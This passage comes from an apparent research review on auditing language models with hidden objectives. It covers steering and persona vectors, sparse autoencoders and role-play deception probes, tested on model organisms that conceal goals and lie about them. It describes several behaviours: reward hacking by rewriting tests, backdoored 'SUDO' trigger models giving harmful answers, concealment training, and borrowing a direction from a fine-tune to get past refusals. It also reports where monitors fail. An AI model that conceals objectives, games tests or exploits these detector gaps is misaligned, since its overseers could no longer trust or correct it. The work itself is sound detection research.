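The effects of steering may also not be specific to the trait, since a large push in any direction can disturb a model. Wu and Henriksson steered three models along seven trait directions while the models answered school exam questions. In Qwen3-4B, steering toward humour lowered the average mark by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, but steering toward the opposite of each trait, including toward "serious" and "factual", also lowered marks. They conclude that the directions often act as general perturbations. Steering Qwen3-32B toward the traits or their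 opposites had no significant effect.

Comparing a trait direction with random directions of the same length helps distinguish the two explanations. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran this comparison, but Zeng did not.

Weak steering can also result from the method used to compute the direction. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared the difference of means with directions fitted by training, at equal coherence. On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference of means reached a trait score of 49.8, while the fitted directions reached at least 87.7. On Qwen2.5-7B, the difference of means did slightly better than the fitted directions. A poor result with one method on one model is therefore weak evidence that the model has no usable direction for the trait.

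### Traits that a prompt cannot bring out

The procedure needs examples of the trait, which it gets by telling the model to display that trait. Zeng used the 53-trait inventory to test how often this works in two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A trait counted as natural if the unsteered model already scored at least 70 out of 100 and steering added no more than 10 points. It counted as steerable if the unsteered model scored below 70 and steering added at least 10 points. The remaining traits counted as intractable, including any for which the procedure produced no usable examples.

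Qwen had 28 steerable traits, 24 natural and one intractable. gpt-oss had 18 steerable, 29 natural and 5 intractable, with evil as a separate case. Natural traits included empathy, trustworthiness and all nine traits on a list for AI agents, such as being ethical or goal-oriented. The traits that responded most to steering were mainly exaggerated or undesirable, such as hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. This is useful for finding bad traits, but it could be a problem for honesty directions, which push a model toward something it may already do by default.

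Zeng could not at first compute the evil direction in gpt-oss because the model refused to answer whenever the word "evil" appeared in its system prompt, which left one of the two sets empty. Zeng avoided the refusals by using a publicly available version of the same model that someone had fine-tuned to put completing the task ahead of honesty and consent. That version's evil score averaged 55.6 when it was told to be evil and 3.8 when it was told to be the opposite. Zeng computed the direction from that version and added it to the original model, whose evil score reached 61.6 at the best layer and strength.

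Most of the answers behind that average must have been either very evil or hardly evil at all, because the standard deviation was 44.4, close to the maximum possible for such an average on a 100-point scale. In the remaining refusals, the model's reasoning headed toward harmful content, identified the problem, and returned to its safety policy. The result should also be treated with caution because gpt-oss judged its own answers, and without random directions for comparison, the experiment can't show how specific the effect is.

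Still, the result suggests that an auditor can borrow a direction from a related model when the model under investigation will not act out a trait. In support of this, Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered the finished OLMo-3 assistant with directions from early pre-training, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the directions from the end of pre-training. Borrowed directions generally had larger effects in Apertus-8B, a second open model, than in OLMo-3, but directions for evil from before about 13 trillion tokens of pre-training had almost no effect on the finished assistant. A borrowed direction therefore needs a steering test in the model where the auditor plans to use it.

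### The same trait in another character

A trait direction computed from one set of prompts is useful in an audit only if the model represents the trait in much the same way in other contexts. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, tested this by recomputing trait directions while the model played different characters. The direction for a trait such as assertiveness changed with the character, and the differences were consistent across traits and characters. They also corresponded to differences in how steering affected the model and in how well probes (detectors trained on activations) worked. Directions computed from the default assistant may therefore become less reliable as a model moves away from that character.

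*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found a more stable direction. It used the default assistant to compute a direction for which of two tasks the model prefers, then had the model play six characters. Steering along this direction changed the chance of choosing a given task from about 5% to about 95%, averaged over the characters. But in open-ended conversation, the same direction seemed to make an evil character more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian. The direction may therefore represent something like "more of what this character wants". If so, whether a high projection is reassuring or alarming would depend on whether the character is helpful or malicious.

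Most model organisms with hidden objectives still behave as helpful assistants, so they probably stay fairly close to the character researchers use to compute the directions. The risk is greater for directions computed from unusual characters, such as the deception directions built from role-play.

The form of the text used to compute a direction seems to matter less. Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed three evil directions, one each from descriptions of a character called Alex, dialogues and stories. Each direction raised evil scores in all three forms. In dialogues, the direction from stories raised scores by 25.5 points, compared with 18.8 for the direction from dialogues.

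The directions may cover only some versions of a trait. The same team sorted the evil answers by motive, separating harm done as a means to an end, out of wounded pride, in the service of an ideal, and for pleasure. Wounded pride and idealism were rare. The AuditBench model that withholds information from users who might harm animals would fit best under idealism, so a direction built from answers like these might capture little of its behavior.

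### How far sycophancy overlaps with other directions

Sycophancy also has several versions. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) computed separate directions for praising a user insincerely, agreeing with a user who is wrong, and agreeing with a user who is right. The cosine similarity between the two agreement directions was about 0.99 in the early layers but fell below 0.2 in the middle layers, so by then the model represented correct and incorrect agreement differently. The praise direction was nearly perpendicular to both at every depth.

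A sycophancy direction therefore depends on the behavior specified in the system prompts. One of Wu and Henriksson's prompts tells the model to agree with users' opinions and say what they want to hear, even if that makes its answers less accurate. A direction computed from this prompt should match the AuditBench model that defers to users who are wrong more closely than it matches the one that flatters everyone.

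Sycophancy is also partly separate from truthfulness. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compared directions for the two in Gemma 3's attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, and found an average cosine similarity of −0.22. Steering toward truthfulness made the model more accurate but no less sycophantic. Steering against sycophancy made it less likely to give in to a user and barely affected its accuracy.

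However, directions that barely overlap can still have similar effects on behaviour. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used directions for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, which Lu and colleagues had released. Each is the difference between the model's average activation in the role and its average activation as the default assistant, and none was designed to target sycophancy. For comparison, the team computed a sycophancy direction from about 2,000 multiple-choice questions, using the activation at the last token of the prompt. This method is older than that of Chen and colleagues, whose directions the team did not test.

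Each test question gave a user's philosophical opinion and two possible answers, one of which agreed with it. Kelkar and colleagues measured the log-odds of the agreeing answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other answer's. They steered two models toward three critical roles (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge). On average, steering toward these roles lowered the log-odds 68% as much as the dedicated direction did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. Yet the role directions all had cosine similarities between −0.17 and 0.17 with the dedicated direction.

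The percentages depend on the measure, and the order of the two models reverses when the measure is how often the model chose the agreeing answer. In Gemma, the three roles cut that rate by an average of 9.2 percentage points, slightly more than the 8.9 points for the dedicated direction. In Qwen, they cut it by 13.0 points, compared with 20.9 for the dedicated direction.

In Qwen, random directions had widely varying effects but lowered the log-odds by 0.76 on average, compared with 1.70 to 2.27 for the role directions at the same strength. Some of the role directions' effect in Qwen may therefore come simply from disturbing the model. Random directions did little in Gemma, so the evidence that the role directions themselves reduce sycophancy is stronger there.

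A role's name also did not reliably predict how steering toward it would affect sycophancy. Steering toward agreeable roles such as Peacekeeper did not consistently make the models more sycophantic. Steering toward Scientist reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but reducing it in Qwen required steering away from Scientist.

In Gemma, the critical roles' cosine similarities with the sycophancy direction were zero or slightly positive. Steering toward the Skeptic therefore left the projection on that direction unchanged or slightly raised it at the steered layer, even though the model became less sycophantic. Someone monitoring only the projection would have missed the change in behaviour or concluded that the model had become more sycophantic.

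## Do sycophancy and malice directions change in a model with a hidden objective?

No published study appears to have measured Chen and colleagues' trait directions in the chocolate model, its Llama copy or the AuditBench models. Zeng presents persona vectors as a tool for auditing, but the two models in that inventory have no known hidden objective. Studies of the model organisms have used other methods. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steers AuditBench models toward honesty, and *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a separate honest persona to review the Llama copy's answers.

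No one has run the experiment, so the evidence is indirect. It suggests that the sycophancy and malice directions would detect a hidden behaviour that is itself sycophantic or malicious, but would mostly fail to detect an aim such as pleasing reward models or favouring Russia.

### Comparing a model before and after training

An auditor can measure the shift along a trait direction as Chen and colleagues did for their fine-tuned models. The auditor gives the same prompts to the original model and the model organism, computes the change in average activation at one layer, $\delta = \bar{h}_{\text{organism}} - \bar{h}_{\text{original}}$, and projects it onto the trait direction $v$.

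The auditor computes $v$ in the original model and uses it for both models. This assumes that training has not changed what the direction represents. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested this assumption in two small models. They computed directions for three concepts, including taking shortcuts, before and after reinforcement learning. The old and new directions had cosine similarities of at least 0.99, even in models that had learned to cheat during training.

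The auditor also has to choose which text to take activations from. If each model writes its own answers, the activations differ partly because the words differ, and a rise along the sycophancy direction may reflect flattery that is visible in the text. If the auditor instead gives both models the same fixed answers, any difference in activations comes from their weights, so this method is better for finding changes that do not show in the text. However, it may miss changes that depend on what the organism would have written itself.

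A model can change a great deal without any shift along a trait direction. Take the sycophancy direction $(3, 4)$ from the earlier example, which has length 5, and suppose that training changes the organism's average activation by $(-8, 6)$. This change has length 10, but its projection is

$$\frac{-8 \times 3 + 6 \times 4}{5} = 0,$$

because the change is at right angles to the direction. Now suppose that a harmless fine-tune changes the activation by only $(1, 1)$. Its projection is $7/5 = 1.4$. The organism has changed about seven times as much, yet only the harmless model seems to have become more sycophantic.

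In a space with thousands of dimensions, most pairs of directions are nearly at right angles. The cosine similarity between two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.014 for Qwen2.5-14B's 5,120-dimensional activations. If training moved those activations by 10 in a random direction, their projection onto the sycophancy direction would typically change by about 0.14.

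The auditor also needs harmless fine-tunes for comparison, because real training does not move activations at random. For example, training on cheerful customer-service conversations might raise the sycophancy projection without giving the model a hidden objective. Suppose five harmless fine-tunes of the same original model have sycophancy shifts of −0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. A shift of 0.8 in the organism would fall within that range, but a shift of 4 would need explaining.

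Ideally, the harmless fine-tunes would copy everything about the organism's training except the objective. For the Llama copy, this could mean documents about another fictional discovery, preference training on a harmless habit, and training to keep quiet about something trivial. AuditBench offers a partial substitute because its 14 behaviours share the same training methods, so an auditor could compare the flattering model with the 13 others trained the same way. This would cancel out the effects of playing PRISM-4 and of concealment training, but it would also hide any change in character shared by all 14 models.

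Averaging can also hide a rare behaviour. If an organism shifts by 5 on the 2% of prompts that bring out its behaviour and not at all on the rest, its average shift is only 0.1. An auditor who doesn't know the behaviour can't select the right prompts, and even researchers who know it can have trouble. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against ordinary Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen. For the other six, a flat projection on those prompts might only mean that the behaviour was mostly absent.

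### What each objective should change

*Steering at the Source* (2026), which also computes persona vectors, defines evil as seeking to harm and manipulate people out of malice and hatred, and sycophancy as putting the user's satisfaction first through praise and agreement. These definitions give some idea of what the directions should detect.

Marks and colleagues define sycophancy in relation to whoever the model is trying to please. The objective of their chocolate model is to please reward models. A user who asks for a sushi recipe and gets one with chocolate in it isn't getting what they want, so this objective could even make the model less sycophantic toward users.

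Marks and colleagues used the control articles in their news test to rule out a general eagerness to please, but the Llama copy may be less selective. In an independent test with 2,250 answers, it followed a stated preference about 80% of the time, whether the prompt attributed the preference to reward models, peer reviewers or general readers. We can't tell whether training caused this without the same test on ordinary Llama. If it did, the change might well show up along a sycophancy direction.

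The original chocolate model also rated its own sycophancy at an average of 8.5 out of 10 when one of the auditing teams asked. It is unclear from the rating whom the model was trying to please. But if the model represents itself as sycophantic in the ordinary sense, its sycophancy projection could rise even though it does not flatter users.

A secret loyalty need not involve malice, and even a sinister-sounding aim can leave the rest of a model's character mostly unchanged. When researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 6,000 examples of a scheming, power-seeking character, the model sought power in many other settings but showed little general misalignment.

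The table applies the same reasoning to several objectives. Its entries are predictions from the definitions, and nobody has tested them.

| Objective or behaviour | Sycophancy direction | Malice direction | Where a change should appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Clear rise | No change | Most answers |
| Defer to Users | Rise, if the direction comes from examples of agreement | No change | Answers to users who are wrong |
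| Contextual Optimism | Rise | No change | Conversations with Anthropic researchers |
| Emotional Bond | Small rise | Small rise, because of the manipulation | Personal conversations |
| Animal Welfare | Possible fall, because it withholds what users ask for | Little change | Requests that could lead to harm to animals |
| Secret Loyalty | No change | Little change | Policy discussions |
| Pleasing reward models | Uncertain | No change | Most answers |

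The prediction for Emotional Bond is modest because emotional validation, one obvious way to make a user attached, is rare among sycophantic answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found this when they sorted the answers by type, as they had done for evil ones. A direction computed from such answers would mostly represent other kinds of sycophancy.

### Models that acquire a bad character

Trait directions should work best on models that misbehave because their character has changed, as may happen in emergent misalignment. A model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code can start praising dictators and recommending crimes, but this largely disappears if the training presents the same code as material for a security course. On the persona account, the model treats its training data as evidence about who is writing. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably untrustworthy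 in other ways, so the model adopts a worse character. Writing the same code to teach security doesn't suggest that the writer is untrustworthy, so the model has no reason to change its character.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested whether this character exists in a model before the harmful training. The paper ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected only the description of the speaker. The paper repeated this in four subject areas and found a small set of directions that the areas largely shared.

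Removing these directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the original directions to a model without harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These results support the persona account, but they come from a single model, and removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in its training data.

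The paper also reports that independently trained misaligned models shared a direction, with a similarity of 0.90 against 0.11 expected by chance. Li and colleagues, however, concluded that no general misalignment direction carries over between fine-tuned models. Because these findings conflict, an auditor can't assume that a malice direction will detect every emergently misaligned model.

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on answers that GPT-5 wrote while playing an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating assistant. The models trained on the evil answers became far more malicious than models trained on merely incorrect advice, and they kept almost all of their general knowledge.

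Su and colleagues also made "persona switch" models, which behave badly only after a trigger such as "SUDO". For each trait, they used 500 examples with the trigger before an ordinary question and an answer showing the trait, and 500 with the same questions, no trigger and normal answers. They computed an evil direction with Chen and colleagues' method and measured the evil Qwen model's projection on it. Both the projection and the behaviour stayed near their usual levels without the trigger and rose sharply with it.

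An auditor who tested this model only on ordinary prompts would find nothing. Harmful requests might not help either, because the evil switch models refused about 95% of them without the trigger. When Su and colleagues combined the trigger with a prompt that suited the evil character, the Llama version gave usable harmful answers 89% of the time and the Qwen version 95%.

Even in a model trained to be evil without any trigger, the projection onto the evil direction could remain near the baseline, as it did when the model refused a direct request for something harmful. The projection rose when the researchers phrased the request to appeal to the character and the model complied. It reflected the model's current behavior more than what the model was capable of.

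These conditions favour a trait direction because the training answers came from prompts asking for malice, much like the prompts used to produce an evil direction, and the models had no concealment training. The results show that a direction can detect an evil character when it is active, but they give little reason to expect that a direction would detect an objective that involves no such character.

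### Evidence from models that cheat on tests

Cheating on a programming test is closer to what the chocolate model does, because the cheating model also pursues a score at the expense of what the user wants. Wu and Tang used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, to solve programming problems. In one version of the training, the models could rewrite the tests that determined their score, although nobody told them to. A second version without that option works as a control.

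Wu and Tang projected the activations onto directions for shortcut-taking, deception and awareness of being evaluated. They had computed each direction from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to code. During training, the shortcut projection rose along with the rate of cheating in models that could cheat, and showed no trend in models that could not.

The shortcut direction also separated individual cheating answers from other answers, with an AUROC of 0.97. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen cheating answer scores higher than a randomly chosen non-cheating one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored only 0.51 to 0.57. The deception direction tracked cheating less consistently than the shortcut direction, which suggested to Wu and Tang that the models represent cheating mainly as an opportunistic shortcut.

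*Breaking Bad* (2026) links cheating to a direction for a task going badly, which is even further from malice. On one task where a model normally cheated 41% of the time, steering it toward "going badly" raised the rate to 87%. On another where it cheated 97% of the time, steering the other way steadily reduced cheating. However, stronger steering left the model largely unable to recognise failure.

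This evidence is indirect, because neither experiment involved a concealed objective or the persona vectors of Chen and colleagues. But it suggests that a direction close to the specific behaviour can work where one for a broad character trait might not. An auditor would need a good guess about what the model is doing to choose "shortcut".

### What other methods find inside these models

Researchers have found clear internal traces of hidden objectives, mostly with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a very large set. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most.

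Marks and colleagues gave the chocolate model 100 ordinary questions and looked at which features were active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the model had written anything. They found 83 features that were active there more than 90% of the time. Two of these concerned flaws in reward models and were active 96% and 91% of the time. The model thus seems to represent information related to its objective in almost every conversation, whatever the subject. However, these features were unusually easy to find because the autoencoder's training data included the documents about the flaws.

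Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar feature in the Llama copy, using an autoencoder trained on ordinary Llama. The feature activates where the model exploits a supposed flaw, such as by adding needless decimals, recommending a film or urging the user to vote. It also activates on the training documents about the Oxford study. In ordinary Llama, though, it activates mainly on technical material such as chemistry and machine learning, so an auditor who relied on a description based on that model could easily overlook it. The team did not test whether finding the feature would have led anyone to the objective.

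Concealment training also changes some of the model's internal features. An independent analysis of the Llama copy compared 3,573 pairs of answers, one hiding the objective and one revealing it, and found 43 features that were consistently more active on the hiding answers. It then tracked four of them through the stages of training. One feature for appreciative, validating replies and another for stock self-descriptions barely distinguished the two kinds of answer until concealment training, after which both were more active on the hiding answers. A third feature already distinguished them before concealment training, once the model had read the documents.

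The texts were the same at every stage, so the differences between stages came from the model. But the texts came from the concealment training data, and the finished model may have responded partly to their familiarity. The appreciative feature suggests that politeness could also affect the measurement. If the model is especially gracious when it evades a question, its sycophancy projection could rise under questioning whatever its objective is.

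In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether such features help an investigator agent. One of the document-trained models casts doubt on laws about AI. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, because features related to AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with a model trained to describe activations in plain language, and in 15 with tools that generate many varied prompts and need no access to activations.

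Sparse autoencoders helped little across the benchmark. For the model that writes code only to satisfy the tests, they surfaced features about the input and output formats of programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about coding and did not check whether the model wrote code just to pass the tests.

Researchers can also study what training changed without using features. Sheshadri and colleagues describe *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), by Julian Minder and colleagues, in which a language-model agent compared activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the training data significantly more accurately than agents that could only question the model. The same comparison yields $\delta$, but a trait projection reduces the change to one number, while the agent looks for anything the change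 contains. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the traces may be clearer in these models than in one whose objective developed gradually over varied training.

None of these findings shows that a sycophancy or malice direction would change. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared persona vectors with features from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns from two models at once. The closest match, between the sycophancy vector and one feature, had a cosine similarity of only 0.38. Even if training shifted a model's activations along that feature alone, the shift along the sycophancy direction would be only 38% as large.

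The evil vector had no close match either. It combined features for violence, manipulation and adversarial prompts, and shared a feature for dramatic prose with the hallucination vector. A feature for AI regulation or flaws in reward models has no obvious connection to any of these.

### Who the model thinks is reading

The result may also depend on how the prompts describe the evaluator. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* computed a direction in Qwen3.6-27B from 270 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair described a script that would check the answer, and the other described a human who would evaluate it. Steering toward automated grading made the model more willing to take violent actions in simulated scenarios and more Machiavellian in its answers to personality questions. Steering toward human evaluation generally had the opposite effect.

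Steering had mixed effects on the model's behavior. In text adventure games, the model killed more but deceived and manipulated less when steered toward automated grading. It was also more sycophantic on three tests when the researchers steered it toward a human reader, though they are less confident in this result than in their main ones.

A commenter repeated part of the work and found that the grading direction was nearly orthogonal to a direction for ruthless versus ethical behaviour (cosine similarity 0.018). With gentle steering, the model chose to kill in one simulated scenario 88% of the time when pushed toward automated grading and 54% when pushed toward a human reader. Pushing it each way along a random direction gave rates of 72% and 66%. Steering toward automated grading therefore made the model choose to kill more often while hardly changing its projection on the ruthless direction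 at the steered layer. That projection might still have changed at later layers.

The prompts had also varied both the evaluator and the criterion, with the script checking correctness and the human judging overall quality. When the commenter separated the two, the violent behaviour depended on the emphasis on correctness, while the changes in personality and truthfulness depended on the kind of evaluator.

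An auditor should therefore measure the shift separately for each setting. Suppose the original model's sycophancy projection is 4.0 when the prompt mentions a human reader and 3.0 when it mentions an automated grader, and the organism's projections are 4.2 and 5.0. The shift is 0.2 with the human reader and 2.0 with the grader, and an average of 1.1 would hide the difference. The chocolate model's objective is to please an automated grader, so a shift that appeared only when the prompt mentioned one would be more informative than a small rise everywhere.

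## Do deception directions respond when a model hides its goal?

Models with very different hidden objectives all deny them when asked, so a deception direction could be more widely useful than one for sycophancy or malice.

So far, directions built from role-play detect many kinds of prompted lies, but they mostly fail on models that learned to lie in training. Larger detectors trained on many thousands of labelled falsehoods do much better on similar models, so the activations may still contain traces of the lie even when the role-play directions fail.

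### Building a direction from role-play

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) built deception directions for two small Llama models by having the models play characters. Eight characters deceive people, mostly by controlling what others find out. They include a spin doctor, a gatekeeper and a cover-up operator. Seven are honest, including a whistleblower, a fact checker and an archivist. Every character answered the same ten questions, which tested whether it would leave something out.

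For each character, the researchers averaged the activations over all of its answers to get one vector. The direction is the average vector of the eight deceptive characters minus the average vector of the seven honest ones:

$$d = \bar{v}_{\text{deceptive}} - \bar{v}_{\text{honest}}.$$

Chen and colleagues' method also subtracts one mean from another, but it starts from a single description of a trait. Averaging over many characters dilutes whatever is peculiar to one of them. If only one of the eight deceivers, the spin doctor, talks like a press release, that habit gets one eighth of the weight in the deceptive average, while anything all eight share keeps its full weight.

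There are two reasons to expect such a direction to work on lies that the researchers did not use to build it. The first is that the role-play direction uses no labelled lies, so it can't pick up the quirks of a particular dataset. A probe trained on labelled lies can learn anything that separates them from honest answers in its training data, such as topic or length. The second reason comes from the view that a chatbot is a character. If a model lies by taking on the character of someone who would lie, its activations should have something in common whether it is hiding an insider trade or playing a spin doctor.

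Mahadik and Skapars found some support for this. The default assistant's vector was close to those of the honest characters, and the direction helped separate lies from honest answers on five deception datasets.

### Results on several kinds of lie

Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt the deception direction for Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on Liars' Bench. In one of the benchmark's datasets, a model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly at other times. At layer 20, where the benchmark's own probes read activations, the direction scored an AUROC of 0.148 on these lies, which means it usually ranked the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies.

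The original deceivers withhold or manage information, but none pretends to be ignorant. The team therefore added four characters who know something and deny it, such as a feigned novice, along with six honest counterparts. A judge model checked the role-play, and the team kept only the 3,599 of 5,250 answers that were fully in character.

The table gives the AUROC of both versions at layer 40, the middle of the model.

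| Kind of lie | Original direction | Widened direction |
|---|---|---|
| Lies in a game of persuasion | 0.865 | 0.912 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.581 | 0.712 |
| False claims of ignorance | 0.593 | 0.912 |
| Concealing insider trading | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Lies that a prompt asks for | 0.974 | 0.978 |
| Average | 0.798 | 0.899 |

For comparison, a probe trained at the same layer on answers given under honest and dishonest instructions averaged 0.778. The widened direction also scored 0.977 on a separate set of Llama's lies, about the same as the probe's 0.971.

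These results are impressive for a method that needs no labelled lies, but they don't hold for every model. The widened direction averaged 0.900 on Gemma 3 27B, 0.762 on Mistral Small 3.1 and 0.441 on Qwen 2.5 72B. Qwen had stayed fully in character in only 28% of its answers. A different prompt raised this to 69% but hardly improved the direction.

A direction can also rank answers well but still miss many lies. At a threshold that flagged 1% of honest answers, the widened direction caught 47% of the lies on Llama and 2% on Qwen.

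It is also unclear how much of the success on Llama has to do with deception. The team built a sycophancy direction by contrasting characters such as a flatterer and a yes-man with critics and sceptics. This direction scored 0.998 on the game of persuasion, 0.985 on insider trading and 0.948 on lies the model was prompted to tell, although none of its characters was chosen to be deceptive. The deception direction may therefore partly detect a manner that liars and flatterers share. However, the sycophancy direction scored only 0.167 on false claims of ignorance.

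How well a probe detects deception depends largely on the deceptive examples used to train it. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions to be honest or dishonest, the layer, the training facts and the tokens. The instructions accounted for 71% of the variation in performance. Across ten datasets, the standard probe averaged 0.689 and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers chose after seeing the results, which an auditor who doesn't know how a model is deceiving people can't do.

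### How well random directions do

An AUROC above 0.5 can reflect a difference other than deception, such as topic. Suppose two lies have projections of 5 and 3, and two honest answers have projections of 4 and 1. The lie has the higher projection in three of the four possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. But if the lies and honest answers also differ in topic, their activations may occupy different regions, and many random directions will point partly from the honest answers toward the lies. Those directions can also give an AUROC above 0.5.

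Al Zami and colleagues therefore scored 1,000 random directions on each set of answers and called the middle 95% of those scores the random band. A random direction is as likely to point the wrong way as the right way, so the band extends both above and below 0.5. If the band's upper edge is 0.82, a random direction could easily match a deception direction's score of 0.70.

The band can be very wide. Its upper edge for false claims of ignorance was 0.926, so even the widened direction's 0.912 falls inside it.

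The team applied the same check to a Gender Secret version of Llama, which adapts its answers to the user's gender but denies knowing it. Both the lies and the honest answers in this test are denials. Role-play directions computed in ordinary Llama scored near chance on the fine-tuned model. The widened direction scored 0.467.

In case fine-tuning had changed how the model represents deception, the team recomputed the directions with the fine-tuned model playing the characters. The best score was 0.641, at a layer the team chose after seeing the results. The random band at that layer extended to about 0.86.

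This is the most direct test so far of role-play deception directions on a model with a trained secret, and the directions showed no sign of deception. The same result could occur if the model didn't hold the belief it denies.

### Lies worded exactly like honest answers

The directions appear to have been detecting claims of ignorance. Llama says it doesn't know the answer in 125 of its 139 lies in that dataset, but in only 135 of its 2,000 honest answers. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations.

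Al Zami and colleagues removed this clue by keeping only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," which left 78 lies and 112 honest answers. The original direction scored 0.715 and the widened one 0.721, both within the random band, which reached 0.733. The scores are well above 0.5 because the replies follow different questions, which also affect the activations.

A direction built only from the ten added characters showed the problem most clearly, because it detected denials whether or not they were true. At the benchmark's usual threshold, it flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest claims to know the answer.

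Results were less consistent on the other models. The directions scored inside the band on Qwen, and the widened direction scored at the band's edge on Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies. On Mistral, the original direction scored 0.784, above the band's upper edge of 0.755, so role-play directions can sometimes detect more than wording.

This test is more like an audit than the rest of the benchmark is. An honest assistant and the chocolate model may both deny having a hidden agenda, so a direction that responds to the words of a denial will not distinguish them.

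Detectors that don't use a fixed direction can have a similar weakness. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but the AUROC on other kinds levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75. Training on one form of claimed inability helped with another, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. The researchers suspect that the detectors learned the surface form of each kind of lie.

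### Measuring what the model knows

Al Zami and colleagues built a separate direction to distinguish denials given when the model knows the answer from identically worded denials given when it doesn't. They used 60 general questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They inserted the same denial after every question, then subtracted the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones. This cancels the effect of the reply's wording and leaves the effects of the questions and of what the model knows.

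This knowledge direction scored 0.793 on Llama's identically worded replies, above the random band. It also scored above the band on Mistral (0.840 against 0.755) and narrowly so on Qwen (0.602 against 0.584), but not on Gemma, where the sample was small.

An experiment by the research group EleutherAI shows that keeping the reply constant doesn't remove every clue. The group collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and attached the same claim of ignorance to all of them. Three other models, given only the text, distinguished the lies from the honest replies with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. They seem to have relied on whether they could answer the question themselves. A detector can therefore do well on identical replies by responding to how well known the answer is, which is related to whether the tested model can answer the question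 but isn't the same thing.

The results on Gender Secret are also inconsistent. The knowledge direction rebuilt inside the fine-tuned Llama scored 0.861, slightly above the random band's upper edge of 0.824. In a control that ran the same conversations through ordinary Llama, the direction scored only 0.629, which suggests that the signal came from the fine-tuned model's internal state rather than the text. But a version of the direction that did not share the benchmark's question format scored 0.747, inside the band. On Mistral's Gender Secret model, the knowledge direction scored 0.440, below chance.

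The control also matters for other model organisms in the benchmark, some of which give false answers when a trigger appears in the prompt. The knowledge direction scored 0.943 and 0.940 on two such Llama models, but it also scored 0.937 on ordinary Llama for both sets of conversations, so it was probably responding to the visible trigger.

### The Aletheia's Quest model organisms

Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest*, a lie-detection competition in the summer of 2026, provided a broader test. Its ten final datasets contained lies from model organisms and from models instructed to lie. Detectors could read the suspect model's activations in one track, but in the other they could only read the conversation and question the model.

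Al Zami and colleagues fixed their method before looking at the final data and scored it on the eight datasets they could access. The table gives their results for the five organisms whose hidden behaviours we discussed in earlier sections. The combined detector adds the widened deception direction to the knowledge direction.

| Hidden behaviour | Deception direction | Combined detector | Top of random band | Best competition entry |
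|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Secret, female | 0.774 | 0.771 | 0.852 | 0.992 |
| Gender Secret, male | 0.714 | 0.798 | 0.813 | 0.986 |
| Animal Welfare | 0.616 | 0.786 | 0.727 | 0.886 |
| Hallucinates Citations | 0.683 | 0.408 | 0.859 | 0.945 |
| Self-Promotion | 0.856 | 0.818 | 0.817 | 0.946 |

The deception direction scored above the band only for Self-Promotion. Adding the knowledge direction improved detection for Animal Welfare but made the detector worse than chance on Hallucinates Citations, where the knowledge direction alone scored 0.239. Each of the three AuditBench behaviours had only 26 to 34 lies, so the exact figures are uncertain.

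Without the models' working notes, the deception direction averaged 0.705 over all eight datasets, which would have placed it 11th among 30 entries. When the team included the notes, the average rose to 0.799, enough for third place. Some of that improvement may come from information that a person could simply read, because a model can write openly in its notes what it hides in its answer.

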